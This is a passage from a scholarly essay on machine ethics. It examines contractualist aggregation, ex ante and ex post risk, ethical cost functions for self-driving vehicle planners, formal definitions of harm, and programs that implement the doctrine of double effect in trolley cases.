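Contractualists who want to save five people rather than one need an argument that does not rely on adding up different people's claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the usual one with six swimmers, five stranded on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard who can reach only one rock before the tide covers both. If there were one swimmer on each rock, a coin toss would be fair. But if the lifeguard still tossed a coin with four more people on the first rock, any of those four could complain that the lifeguard was acting exactly as if they were not there. The claims of one swimmer on each rock balance, and the claims of the other four are unopposed, so they break the tie.

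Scanlon used a version of this argument in 1998. Michael Otsuka objected that it implicitly adds claims together. On its own, the second swimmer's claim is no stronger than the lone swimmer's. It decides the case only when combined with the first swimmer's claim, and the individualist restriction seemed to forbid combining claims. A contractualist can answer that the second swimmer's complaint is about being ignored, which happens to that swimmer individually. But the lone swimmer could also complain of being ignored under a rule that gives him no chance of rescue.

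The tie-breaker argument also gives trivial claims too much weight if any unmatched claim can break a tie. In an example from Frances Kamm, we can save one person's life, or save another person's life and cure a third person's sore throat. It seems wrong to let the sore throat decide who lives. The argument also doesn't apply when the claims are unequal, as they usually are on a road.

### Many small harms

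In Scanlon's television example, equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician in the transmitter room, and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would mean interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks we should free him immediately, however many people are watching. Anyone who adds up harms has to admit that some number of disappointed viewers would be enough to justify leaving him there.

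Parfit's 1978 paper explains such judgments differently, by the priority we give to whoever would be worst off. The two explanations can support different choices when the person facing the greater harm is already better off than everyone else. For example, we might have to choose between saving one person with arthritis from going blind and saving some number of blind people from getting arthritis. Someone who would help the blind people if there were enough of them does not really object to adding up smaller harms.

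Parfit returned to the point in *On What Matters* with two cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. In the first, Blue faces 100 days of pain and many others face 10 days each, and most people would treat Blue. In the second, everyone faces 100 days, and we can either spare Blue all 100 or spare everyone, including Blue, 10. Comparing single complaints favours Blue again, which Parfit calls clearly false. We can't tell from the transmitter room case whether the strength of Jones's complaint matters or how badly off he is, because he has the strongest complaint and is also the worst off.

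Refusing to add harms together is least attractive when the harms are nearly equal. Suppose that either one person will suffer agony for a hundred years or a million people will each suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The one person has the strongest individual complaint, by a day, but it is hard to believe that the million should give way. Limited aggregation is an attempt to accommodate both this case and Jones. In the version Alex Voorhoeve proposed in 2014, a claim counts only if its strength is at least t × s, where s is the strength of the strongest competing claim and t is a fraction between 0 and 1. We add up the claims that count on each side and should satisfy those with the larger total.

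Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, adapts this into a rule for vehicles, "Minimize Relevant Harms". Under this rule, a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or start a rockslide that will crush a thousand empty parked cars should start the rockslide. Kauppinen does not specify t, but its value can decide what the vehicle should do in the brake-failure case. If people's claims are proportional to their risks, each of the five people on the road has a claim one third as strong as the pedestrian's. If t is one third or less, their claims count and total 1.5 against the pedestrian's 0.9, so the vehicle swerves. If t is higher, their claims don't count and the vehicle stays on course.

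One way to set t is to ask whether a person facing the smaller harm could decently put it ahead of a stranger's larger one. Parfit suggests that someone could decently save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, but not his own umbrella. This test excludes the umbrella without reference to any crash. It is less helpful for a 0.3 risk of death, which most people would take very seriously.

### When cases are combined

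Joe Horton objects that views of this kind give inconsistent verdicts when cases are combined. The problem can be shown with an example in which saving a life has a strength of 10, saving a leg 6 and saving a finger 3, each leg or finger belongs to a different person, and t is one half.

| Choice | Claims that count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two legs, or five fingers | 12 against 15 | Save the fingers |
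| Ann's life, or Ben's life | 10 against 10 | Save either |
| Ann's life and two legs, or Ben's life and five fingers | 22 against 10 | Save Ann and the legs |

Someone who faced the first two choices separately could save the five fingers and then save Ben. In the third choice, the same combination is available but forbidden, because a finger is worth less than half of Ann's life and so no longer counts.

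Removing an option can also change which of the remaining options is permissible. Suppose a rescuer can save one life, two legs or five fingers. The legs beat the life by 12 to 10, and the fingers don't count. If the life turns out to be impossible to save, the fingers count again and beat the legs by 15 to 12. This violates the Chernoff property from Limarga and colleagues' list, which requires a permissible plan to stay permissible when other plans are removed. A vehicle that dropped an unworkable manoeuvre from its list could therefore change its choice among the others.

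Defenders of limited aggregation can reply that equal claims should cancel before anyone tests for relevance. Ann's and Ben's claims then drop out of the third choice, and the rescuer should save the fingers, as in the first. But if Ben had slightly less to lose than Ann, their claims would not cancel exactly, and the verdict would reverse again. The rule would need a further clause about near matches. Defenders can also reply that the third choice is different because lives are at stake in it, and fingers seem trivial beside lives. That is hard to accept when one of the two will die whatever the rescuer does. Horton concludes that we should always aggregate, which avoids these inconsistencies and implies that enough football fans can outweigh Jones.

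### Objecting to a risk or to a death

The calculation with t treated a 0.3 risk of death as a weaker claim than a 0.9 risk. This is the ex ante view, on which people object to the risks they face beforehand. On the ex post view, they object to what happens to them, so anyone who dies has the same complaint however small the risk was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon favoured the ex post view in 1998, but he and most other contractualists now prefer the ex ante view or a mixture of the two.

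The brake failure comes out differently depending on the view and on whether numbers count:

| What the vehicle minimises | Stay on course | Swerve | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante: the strongest complaint about a risk | 0.3 | 0.9 | Stay |
| Ex post: the chance that anyone has a complaint about dying | 0.832 | 0.9 | Stay, narrowly |
| Ex post: the expected number of such complaints | 1.5 | 0.9 | Swerve |

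If seven people were on the road instead of five, the 0.832 would rise to 0.918 and the second row would also favour swerving. A contractualist who accepts the tie-breaker can use the third row. Every victim's complaint is equally strong ex post, so the complaints of the extra victims are unmatched, and the contractualist reaches the same result as the consequentialist.

The ex post view seems to rule out ordinary activities such as driving. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob benefits for years from living in a city where people drive, and then a careful driver kills him while he is walking his dog. His complaint about dying is much stronger than anybody's complaint about doing without a car. The ex ante view avoids this problem, because a very small risk can be worth accepting for a life made easier by cars. It has more difficulty with Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path.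 Falling debris might kill him, and he neither wants nor gets anything from aviation. The best reply is that Jeb does benefit from a general freedom to pursue one's own way of life even when this imposes small risks on others, but this reply would not justify imposing a 0.9 risk on a pedestrian.

### Frick's vaccines and the identified victim

Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a choice between two vaccines for a million children, all of whom will otherwise die of a virus. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise leaves the child unharmed. About 1,000 children will die if we choose the second, and ex post their complaints are far stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg. But a doctor with a single patient could choose the second vaccine for that child's own sake. Frick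 thinks the choice is still permissible for a million children, because we can justify it to each child by pointing to that child's own prospects.

Now suppose a genetic test reveals which 1,000 children the second vaccine will fail to protect. The number of deaths is the same, but the vaccine can no longer be justified to those children as a good bet for them, so the ex ante view forbids it. Critics find it odd that the verdict depends on knowing who the victims are. Sophia Reibetanz's example strengthens their objection. A hundred people are working in a field with a hidden mine that is certain to injure one of them seriously. Z can disarm it, but will then catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. If the pneumonia counts as 1 and the injury as 10, each worker's 1% risk gives them a complaint of 0.1. Z's complaint is 1, so Z may refuse, even though someone is certain to suffer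 the worse harm. If somebody discovered which worker would step on the mine, that worker's complaint would be 10 and Z would have to disarm it.

Better sensors would have the same effect on a vehicle. Suppose its sensors show that one of the five people on the road is certain to be killed if it stays on course, while the other four each face a risk of 0.125. Expected deaths are still 1.5, but the strongest complaint against staying has risen from 0.3 to 1, so the vehicle must now swerve. A defender of the ex ante view can reply that it should swerve, because a particular person will now die unless it does, but must then accept that a vehicle's duties depend on the resolution of its cameras.

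Contractualist verdicts also depend on when people are supposed to object. An ex ante contractualist can approve a policy of swerving into one pedestrian to save five people if all six consider it before they know which of them will be the pedestrian, but in the half-second before the crash the pedestrian can object. Kamm's ambulance case raises the same difficulty. Many people would let a city's ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed, but would not forbid drivers to brake for a pedestrian they can see, even if the five patients would die as a result. Some contractualists therefore consider objections from both times. But in software, even the instruction not to brake is written in advance, so a developer cannot easily tell whether to judge it like the speeding policy or like a ban on braking for a visible pedestrian.

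### Claims and valences

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure that borrows Scanlon's ban on adding up different people's claims. In its ethical valence theory, everyone near the vehicle has a claim on it, and the claim is stronger the worse the person's injuries would be. Everyone also has a valence, a rank that represents how socially acceptable it is to protect them. A "moral profile" then settles conflicts between the passengers and everyone else. Under the risk-averse altruism profile, the vehicle protects whoever has the highest valence, unless this puts its own passengers at severe risk. Under the threshold egoism profile, it protects its passengers, unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

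In the worked example, the vehicle has to hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall, and the pedestrian has the highest valence.

| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 metres per second | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 metres per second | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, every collision counts as severe, so each profile fails to protect the person it normally protects. The altruistic vehicle runs over a young pedestrian in the case where the impact is most likely to kill. This happens because the procedure only checks whether injuries exceed a threshold, when it needs to compare them. The passengers' and the pedestrian's injuries both exceed the threshold, and the procedure doesn't take into account whose would be worse.

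Numbers still count in choices between groups, despite the ban on adding claims, because Evans and colleagues give preference to the group with more high-ranking members. If all six people in the brake failure have the same rank, the five take precedence and the altruistic vehicle swerves. The ranks are also contentious. The example uses age, which Germany's ethics commission on automated driving forbids as a ground for choosing between people, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge.

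### A planner that weights several principles

The most influential attempt to combine the principles is the planner that Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp describe in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which a journal published in 2023. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each would impose on every road user. Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm, on a scale from 0 to 1 that depends on speed, mass, angle and point of impact, and not on age or sex. The planner sets aside paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless nothing else is available, and takes the cheapest of the rest. The ethical part of the cost is

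J = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

J_B is the average risk, J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, and J_M is the greatest harm anyone could suffer. J_R reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for the danger.

Suppose that the planner considers only the six people in the brake failure, that death counts as a harm of 1, and that nobody is responsible.

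| Term | Stay on course | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk, J_B | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Inequality, J_E | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Greatest possible harm, J_M | 1 | 1 |
| Sum with equal weights | 1.35 | 1.45 |

The vehicle stays on course, and would swerve only if average risk had more than twice the weight of inequality. The term for the worst-off is the same for both options, because it ignores probability and somebody could die either way. Leben's maximin rule would have distinguished between them, because it compares chances of survival.

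The inequality term can also let people who are not at risk change the vehicle's choice. If the planner detects two more people who are safe whichever way the vehicle goes, the first two terms come to 0.348 for staying and 0.338 for swerving, so the vehicle swerves instead of staying. The five at risk now differ from three safe people instead of one, so staying scores as more unequal. Nobody could reasonably object to a manoeuvre on the ground that two strangers further down the road are safe. Geisslinger and colleagues divided each term by the number of people or pairs to keep the size of the crowd from distorting the result, but this does not prevent the reversal.

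Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish version, which considered only the vehicle's own risk, and a standard version, which ignored risk. They set all the ethical weights equal and left out responsibility because the simulated road users did not react to the vehicle. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical version exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one, with little added risk to the vehicle. In the simulated collisions, however, third parties as a whole suffered about as much harm under both versions, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of accidents. The results show that the cost function shifts risk in the intended direction, but the researchers leave the choice of weights to what they call a social consensus.

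Responsibility may be the hardest term to estimate. Kauppinen argues that a driver should not steer at a man on a footpath to avoid three students who have recklessly jumped a wall into the road, because the students created the danger. But three marathon runners who jump a barrier after following misleading signs have done nothing to forfeit protection. The planner assigns responsibility by checking whether a person has gone somewhere the traffic rules do not allow, and by that test the runners are as responsible as the students. Kauppinen thinks human drivers have an advantage in telling such cases apart, and counts this as a reason to restrict self-driving vehicles where they have to mix with people.

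### Work since the planner

In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticise the planner for taking some ethical principles out of context and for combining principles that can conflict, as they do in the table above. In the doctoral thesis *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, Poszler (2024) proposes another decision model for hazardous situations and lists value-laden terms that still need a technical definition.

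Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the first three terms of the cost function to train a driving agent by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. They trained it on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 new ones. With the strictest limit on risk, the average results were:

| Version | Risk to the vehicle | Risk to others |
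|---|---|---|
| No ethical cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The ethical version was safer even for its own passengers. Li and Okhrin attribute this to the way road users affect one another. With the loosest limit, though, the selfish version protected the vehicle slightly better (0.025 against 0.031), and results varied widely between scenarios. If caution usually benefits everyone, the dispute about whether numbers count will seldom matter in everyday driving. It still matters in a brake failure, where no option is better for all six people.

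*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* raises a different objection, that Geisslinger's planner relies entirely on the vehicle's own view of the risk. Overtaking through another driver's blind spot may be safe according to the vehicle's sensors, while the other driver doesn't know it is about to happen. In 683 simulated scenarios, a planner that gave equal weight to both perspectives accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for itself than a selfish one and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. A planner that considered only other people's perspectives did worst overall, because it put its own vehicle in so much danger. The simulations used hand-set values for the other drivers' uncertainty, since models of what people expect a vehicle to do are still rudimentary. An ex ante contractualist would also need such models, or a reason why people may object only to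 the risks that the vehicle's own sensors detect.

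## Trolley cases in formal models: harming, allowing and using someone as a means

The planners in the previous section evaluate who is at risk, how likely each harm is and how severe it would be, all of which are the same in Switch and Footbridge. A machine that is supposed to turn the trolley but not push the heavy man off the bridge also needs information about how the deaths come about, which might include what causes them or whether the rescue depends on them.

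### When a second cause stands ready

Under the simple definition, an act harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a case that challenges this definition. Rebels camped near a group of refugees are about to attack and kill them all. A military drone that cannot clearly tell the two camps apart bombs one to protect the refugees, but hits the refugees' camp. The refugees would have died anyway, so under this definition the drone did not harm them, even though it killed them.

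Beckers and colleagues borrow a solution from philosophers, who met the same problem when they tried to define causes. They describe the situation with a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. To find out whether the bomb caused the deaths, we imagine that the drone never dropped it, but we may hold other facts as they actually were, including that the rebels killed nobody. With no bomb and no killing by the rebels, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths.

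The definition of harm also needs a standard of comparison, the default utility, which is roughly how well off the person could expect to be. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The person ends up below the default.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have left the person worse off. The drone's bombing is a strict harm because the refugees would have been no worse off without it.

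An action can harm someone without strictly harming them, as in an example where a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Bob, the self-driving car's driver, is supposed to have 10 seconds to take over, so the car doesn't alert him and steers into the safety fence. This injures him, but much less severely than the crash would have. The car harmed Bob because, if we hold fixed the fact that it never hit the stationary car, he would have been unhurt without the swerve. It did not strictly harm him, because the real alternative was a worse crash. Bob disagrees because he thinks he could have steered around the stationary car if he had been alerted. If we add that option to the model, the harm becomes strict. The definition can't settle who is right, but it shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options the car had.

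The choice of default can also determine whether something counts as harm. If a customer leaves no tip, Beckers and colleagues think the waiter suffers harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. They regard this flexibility as an advantage, and it does fit how people talk about harm, but it means a programmer has to justify one more number, the default.

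Sarmiento and colleagues, who devised the example of the two factories that pollute a village's river, use a different account of causation in their 2022 paper on action languages. It formalises a test from the legal scholar Richard Wright, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. One factory's waste, together with the river's course to the village, was enough to make the water untreatable, and the river's course alone would not have been. The same is true of the other factory's waste, so each factory is a cause. On the definition that Beckers and colleagues use, only the two factories together are a cause, and each is part of it. A program that controls one factory and checks whether that factory's discharge harms the villagers could therefore get different answers from the two accounts.

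### Why maximising utility can cause needless harm

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

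| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 80% | 80% |
| Patients who recover but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Patients who die but would have recovered untreated | 0% | 10% |

The recovery rates are equal, so an agent that maximises expected survival has no reason to prefer either treatment. Doctors prefer treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. To capture this preference, Richens and colleagues define the expected harm of an action *a* as

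h(a) = E[ max{0, U(default) − U(a)} ]

where U is the patient's utility and E the expected value. Cases in which the action left the patient better off count as zero here and go into a separate total, the expected benefit. The gain in expected utility over the default is the benefit minus the harm, which is 30% for both treatments. A harm-averse agent instead maximises

benefit − (1 + λ) × harm

where λ is a positive number that represents how much extra weight harm receives. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.3 and treatment 2 scores 0.4 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

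Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and causes less expected harm. They prove that if a person's utility depends even modestly on outcomes, the environment can change so that an agent maximising this utility may choose a strictly harmful action. The result is limited, because such an agent can do this only when another action has equal expected utility, as with the two treatments. Breaking ties in favour of less harm would solve the problem, but the agent would have to estimate what would have happened to each patient without treatment, which it cannot infer from recovery rates alone.

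A further theorem covers any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and what happens afterwards. It is more worrying because it applies to the obvious shortcut of penalising the harmful treatment by hand. If a developer penalises deaths that follow treatment 2, the agent will correctly choose treatment 1. But if the drugs later change so that treatment 1 kills 20% and treatment 2 is harmless, the agent will keep choosing treatment 1 because of the penalty, however much new data it learns from. An agent that calculates harm from a correct causal model would switch. The theorem establishes only that such a change is possible, not how often one would happen.

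Harm aversion can also matter without any such change. In a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, the dose with the greatest average effect was not much better than slightly lower doses. Choosing a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while giving up 2% of the improvement in symptoms.

### Two definitions, two free choices

Richens and colleagues disagree with Beckers and colleagues about cases where a second cause would have done harm if the first had not. When a thief robs Bob just before another thief would have done so, Richens and colleagues get the right verdict, that the first thief harmed Bob, by ignoring the causal path that runs through the second thief. They let the modeller decide when to ignore a path because they think people judge cases with the same causal structure differently. In one case, a thief steals $1 from Bob and so prevents a better thief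 from stealing $2. In another, a rescuer who cannot reach a captive shoots him painlessly and so prevents his captor from torturing him to death. Richens and colleagues want to say that the thief harmed Bob and that the rescuer, all things considered, did not harm the captive. Beckers and colleagues reply that a modeller who can choose which paths to ignore can tailor the results.

Their own definition also has counterexamples. In one from Richens and colleagues, an officer decides not to swim out to his drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried to rescue him, a second sharpshooter would have shot the soldier instead. If we hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter never fired, the soldier would have survived a rescue attempt, so the officer's decision counts as a harm. That is hard to accept, because nothing the officer could have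 done would have saved the soldier.

Both definitions can be applied to Switch by treating the harm to each person separately and adding up the results. If the default is that everyone lives, then on the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* the bystander harms one person by turning the trolley and five by leaving it alone. To say that a bystander who does nothing merely allows the five to die, we have to lower the default for people already in a trolley's path. The definition in *Counterfactual harm* allows us to take doing nothing as the default action. Doing nothing then harms nobody, and turning the trolley brings a benefit of 5 and a harm of 1. The bystander should turn it if 5 − (1 + λ) is greater than zero, which means λ must be below 4.

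If staying on course is the default in the brake-failure case, swerving has an expected benefit of 1.5 and an expected harm of 0.9, so the vehicle should swerve only if λ is below about 0.67. A machine with λ = 1 would therefore turn the trolley in Switch but stay on course when its brakes fail. But Thomson said that a tram driver who stays on course drives into the five. If the same is true of the vehicle, staying on course is not obviously the right default.

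None of this distinguishes Switch from Footbridge. Pushing the heavy man also brings a benefit of 5 and a harm of 1, so any λ that permits turning the trolley permits pushing him. These definitions can distinguish harming from allowing harm, and a death the agent caused from one that would have happened anyway, but the two cases don't differ in either respect, because in both the agent who acts causes one death and prevents five.

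### The doctrine of double effect as a program

The doctrine of double effect looks at the role that the harm plays in the rescue. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turn it into a program, partly because experiments suggest that people's judgments about trolley cases follow it. They allow an act if it satisfies six clauses:

1. The act is not forbidden in itself.
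2. Its good effects exceed its bad effects by more than a set amount, γ.
3. The agent intends a good effect.
4. The agent does not intend any bad effect.
5. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
6. The agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the act.

Clause 5 requires a test for whether the bad effect is a means to the good one. The program deletes every statement about the people or things involved in the bad effect and checks whether the good effect still follows. If it does, the bad effect is only a side effect. This is close to Thomson's test for using someone.

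Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated both cases with two people on the main track instead of five. They gave each death a value of −1 and set γ to 0.5. They left clause 6 out of the program because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would have preferred.

| Clause | Turning the trolley in Switch | Pushing the man in Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not forbidden | Pass | Pass |
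| 2. Enough net good | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Intends a good effect | Pass | Pass |
| 4. Intends no bad effect | Pass | Pass |
| 5. Harm is not a means | Pass | Fail |
| 6. Would rather not have to act | Not tested | Not tested |

In Switch, the trolley leaves the main track whether or not anybody is standing on the side track. In Footbridge, nothing could stop the trolley if the heavy man were not there. The program computes its verdicts on both cases within a couple of seconds, and they match Thomson's.

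Surprisingly, the push passes clause 4, though most people would say that someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley intends him to be hit. The program derives intentions from obligations. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord specify that the agent ought to save the people on the main track, and the program infers that the agent intends to save them. It does not check what else the agent must intend to carry out the plan. In these simulations, only clause 5 distinguishes the two cases.

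We can apply the same clauses to the brake failure by using expected deaths, although the program cannot handle uncertainty. Swerving has a net gain of 0.6, just above a γ of 0.5, and the pedestrian's death would be a side effect, as in Switch. Unless the program forbids steering at people on pavements, the doctrine permits the vehicle to swerve. Foot's hospital gas counterexample applies to the program too, for the same reasons.

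Testing for means by removing people can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the only way to divert a trolley is to shout to a signalman, who throws the lever and is then killed by falling debris. Without the signalman, nobody would have diverted the trolley, so the program would count his death as a means of saving the five, even though only his help was needed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition far from perfect and mention a related difficulty with events that involve the same objects.

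### From single acts to plans

Robots usually carry out sequences of actions, and judging each action separately can give the wrong result. A utilitarian robot that did this could never accept a small loss now for the sake of a large gain later. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, therefore apply moral principles to whole plans. They give a number to every action and every fact, positive if it is good and negative if it is bad, and define six principles:

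- The deontological principle permits a plan if none of its actions is bad in itself.
- The utilitarian principle permits a plan if no other reachable final state is better.
- The do-no-harm principle forbids a plan if leaving out some of its actions would have avoided a harm.
- The Asimovian principle, which takes its name from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, forbids a plan if any other plan would have avoided a harm.
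- The do-no-instrumental-harm principle forbids a plan that uses a harm as a means.
- The double-effect principle combines the deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm principles with requirements that the goal include something good and nothing bad, and that the final state be good on balance.

For Switch and Footbridge, the principles give these verdicts:

| Principle | Turn the trolley in Switch | Push the man in Footbridge | Do nothing in either case |
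|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Asimovian | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do no instrumental harm | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The last entry results from how Lindner and colleagues word the final requirement. If the agent does nothing, five people die and one survives, for a total of −4, so the final state is not good on balance. The double-effect principle therefore forbids both pushing the man and leaving him alone in Footbridge. A developer could avoid this by requiring a plan to be better than doing nothing, which is closer to how philosophers usually understand the doctrine.

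The do-no-harm principle also inherits the weakness of the simple definition of harm. The refugees would die even without the bombing, so the principle permits the drone to bomb them.

Checking a whole plan takes much more work than checking a single action. Suppose a robot plans to put out a fire in a building and later relight it. The building burns whether the robot follows the plan or does nothing, but it would be safe if the robot skipped only the second step. Checking the do-no-harm principle therefore requires considering every way of leaving out some of the actions, and each additional action doubles the number of ways. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking the deontological principle is quick, whereas checking do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm and double effect is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking the utilitarian and Asimovian principles is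 PSPACE-complete and probably harder still, because it requires comparing the plan with everything else the robot could have done.

Lindner and colleagues test whether a harm is a means by deleting the harmful effect and leaving the person in place. This handles the signalman correctly, because the five are still safe if we delete his death and keep his pull on the lever. But the result depends on how the programmer describes the harm. In their model of Footbridge, pushing the man has a single effect, "dead on the track". Without that effect, he is still on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so his death is a means. If the programmer had written "on the track" and "dead" as separate facts, we could delete his death and leave him on the track, where he would still stop the trolley. His death would then count as a side effect, and the do-no-instrumental-harm principle would permit the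 push.

Both tests also fail when a plan uses more people than it needs. Suppose a robot pushes two heavy men off the bridge when either alone would have stopped the trolley. The rescue still succeeds if we remove either man, or delete either death, so neither death counts as a means. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle would then permit pushing two men even though it forbids pushing one. The double-effect principle would still forbid pushing two, but only because Lindner and colleagues gave every push a value of −1 at the start.

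### How much of the verdict did the programmer write?

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, object to models in which the programmer has already made the moral judgment. One of their examples is a program by Pereira and colleagues that prohibits intentional killing. It identifies an intentional killing by looking up a statement that the action ends in one, so the programmer has to make that judgment again for every new scenario.

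Berreby and colleagues divide the reasoning into four parts. An action model tracks what happens, and a causal model identifies which events led to which. Neither contains any moral information. A model of the Good specifies what is valuable, such as respect for particular rights, and a model of the Right determines which actions are permissible. A developer can replace one part and keep the others. For example, if they apply two moral theories to the same causal history, any difference in the verdicts must come from the theories.

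Their causal model uses only actual events and facts, without considering alternatives. An event causes a fact if it brings that fact about, a fact contributes to an event if it is a precondition of it, and the program follows these links from the action to the harm. This works well for the drone, because the bomb leads to the deaths and the rebels' attack, which never happens, cannot interfere with the result. A rescue is harder to model, because saving the five means that a collision does not occur, and the chain cannot include an event that never took place. A programmer has to represent prevention separately.

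By this standard, Lindner and colleagues' deontological verdict on Footbridge is a programmer's judgment, since the principle forbids the push only because they scored it at −1. Suppose the agent could instead pull a lever that opens a trapdoor under the heavy man. If all lever-pulling scores 0, as it does in their version of Switch, the deontological principle permits dropping him in front of the trolley. A modeller who thinks this is as bad as pushing him can score the new lever at −1, but the verdict would still come from the modeller.

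### Loop

In Loop, only the one man's body keeps the trolley from reaching the five. Thomson thought the agent may still turn the trolley, since an extra stretch of track behind the man could hardly make that much moral difference. This verdict is a problem for every test of means described so far.

| Test | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the person | Side effect | Means | Means |
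| Delete "hit and dead" as a single fact | Side effect | Means | Means |
| Delete only the death | Side effect | Side effect | Side effect |
| Thomson's verdict on acting | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

The first two tests forbid turning the trolley in Loop, and the third permits the push in Footbridge. None fits Thomson's verdicts, because the agent relies on a man's body to stop the trolley in both cases.

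Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect for cases like Loop. As Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explain it, the doctrine allows an agent to benefit from a harm that serves as a means, provided the agent does not explicitly intend the harm. They say that their fifth clause already covers the doctrine. It is hard to see how, since that clause forbids any harm that serves as a means, whatever the agent intends. If we drop it and rely on the clauses about intention, the program would permit turning the trolley in Loop, but it would also permit pushing the heavy man, since the simulated push passed those clauses too. To separate the two cases by intention, the program would need to represent the difference between pushing a man so that the trolley hits him and turning a trolley knowing that it will hit him and stop.

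Another option is to program Thomson's own explanation. The program would have to record whether an act diverts a threat or creates one, and whether what the agent does to someone violates a right, regardless of the results. It would then permit turning the trolley in both Switch and Loop but forbid pushing a man. It would also forbid opening a trapdoor under him if its list of rights covered that act. Thomson designed her account to fit these verdicts, so the fit does not settle whether the explanation is a legitimate addition to a moral theory.

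A developer who is unsure about Loop could forbid any plan that depends on someone being in the way. More people would die in a real Loop case as a result, but such cases must be extremely rare. Wrongly permitting plans like the push could be a far more common mistake, because a planner that searches through thousands of manoeuvres may find many ways to use a person as an obstacle.

### Can a machine use someone as a means?

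The doctrine of double effect assumes that an agent has intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving systems in the same situation, each of which must hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The doctrine forbids this system's act and permits the other's, although an observer would see no difference between them. Verifying that a machine complies with the doctrine therefore requires access to its intentions. A conventional planner's intentions are easy to check because it receives its goal as an input. With a black box, the best we can do is ask the system what it intends and rely on an honest answer.

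Even a planner's goal may not be an intention in the sense that matters morally. Many people think that a pilot who kills civilians to frighten the enemy does something worse than one who bombs a weapons factory and foresees that the same number of civilians nearby will die. They think this partly because of the first pilot's attitude towards his victims. A machine has no such attitude. If pushing the heavy man off the footbridge is also wrong partly because of the pusher's attitude, then a robot might be permitted to push him even though no human may, and people could make a wrong act permissible by handing it over to a machine.

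Duties raise a similar difficulty. On a common view, my right not to be pushed off a bridge consists in other people's duty not to push me. A robot that cannot understand duties seems to have none. If it pushes me, it is unclear who has violated my right, and my death starts to look like bad luck, like being hit by a boulder.

The natural reply is that we should judge the people who designed the robot, because they can understand duties and they decided what it would do. A developer who programs a robot to push people in front of trolleys has a plan that depends on using somebody's body, whatever the robot's attitude to the plan, if it has one. The heavy man can object to being part of this plan, and the robot's lack of malice doesn't weaken his objection. The developer is still to blame even if they leave before the trolley arrives.

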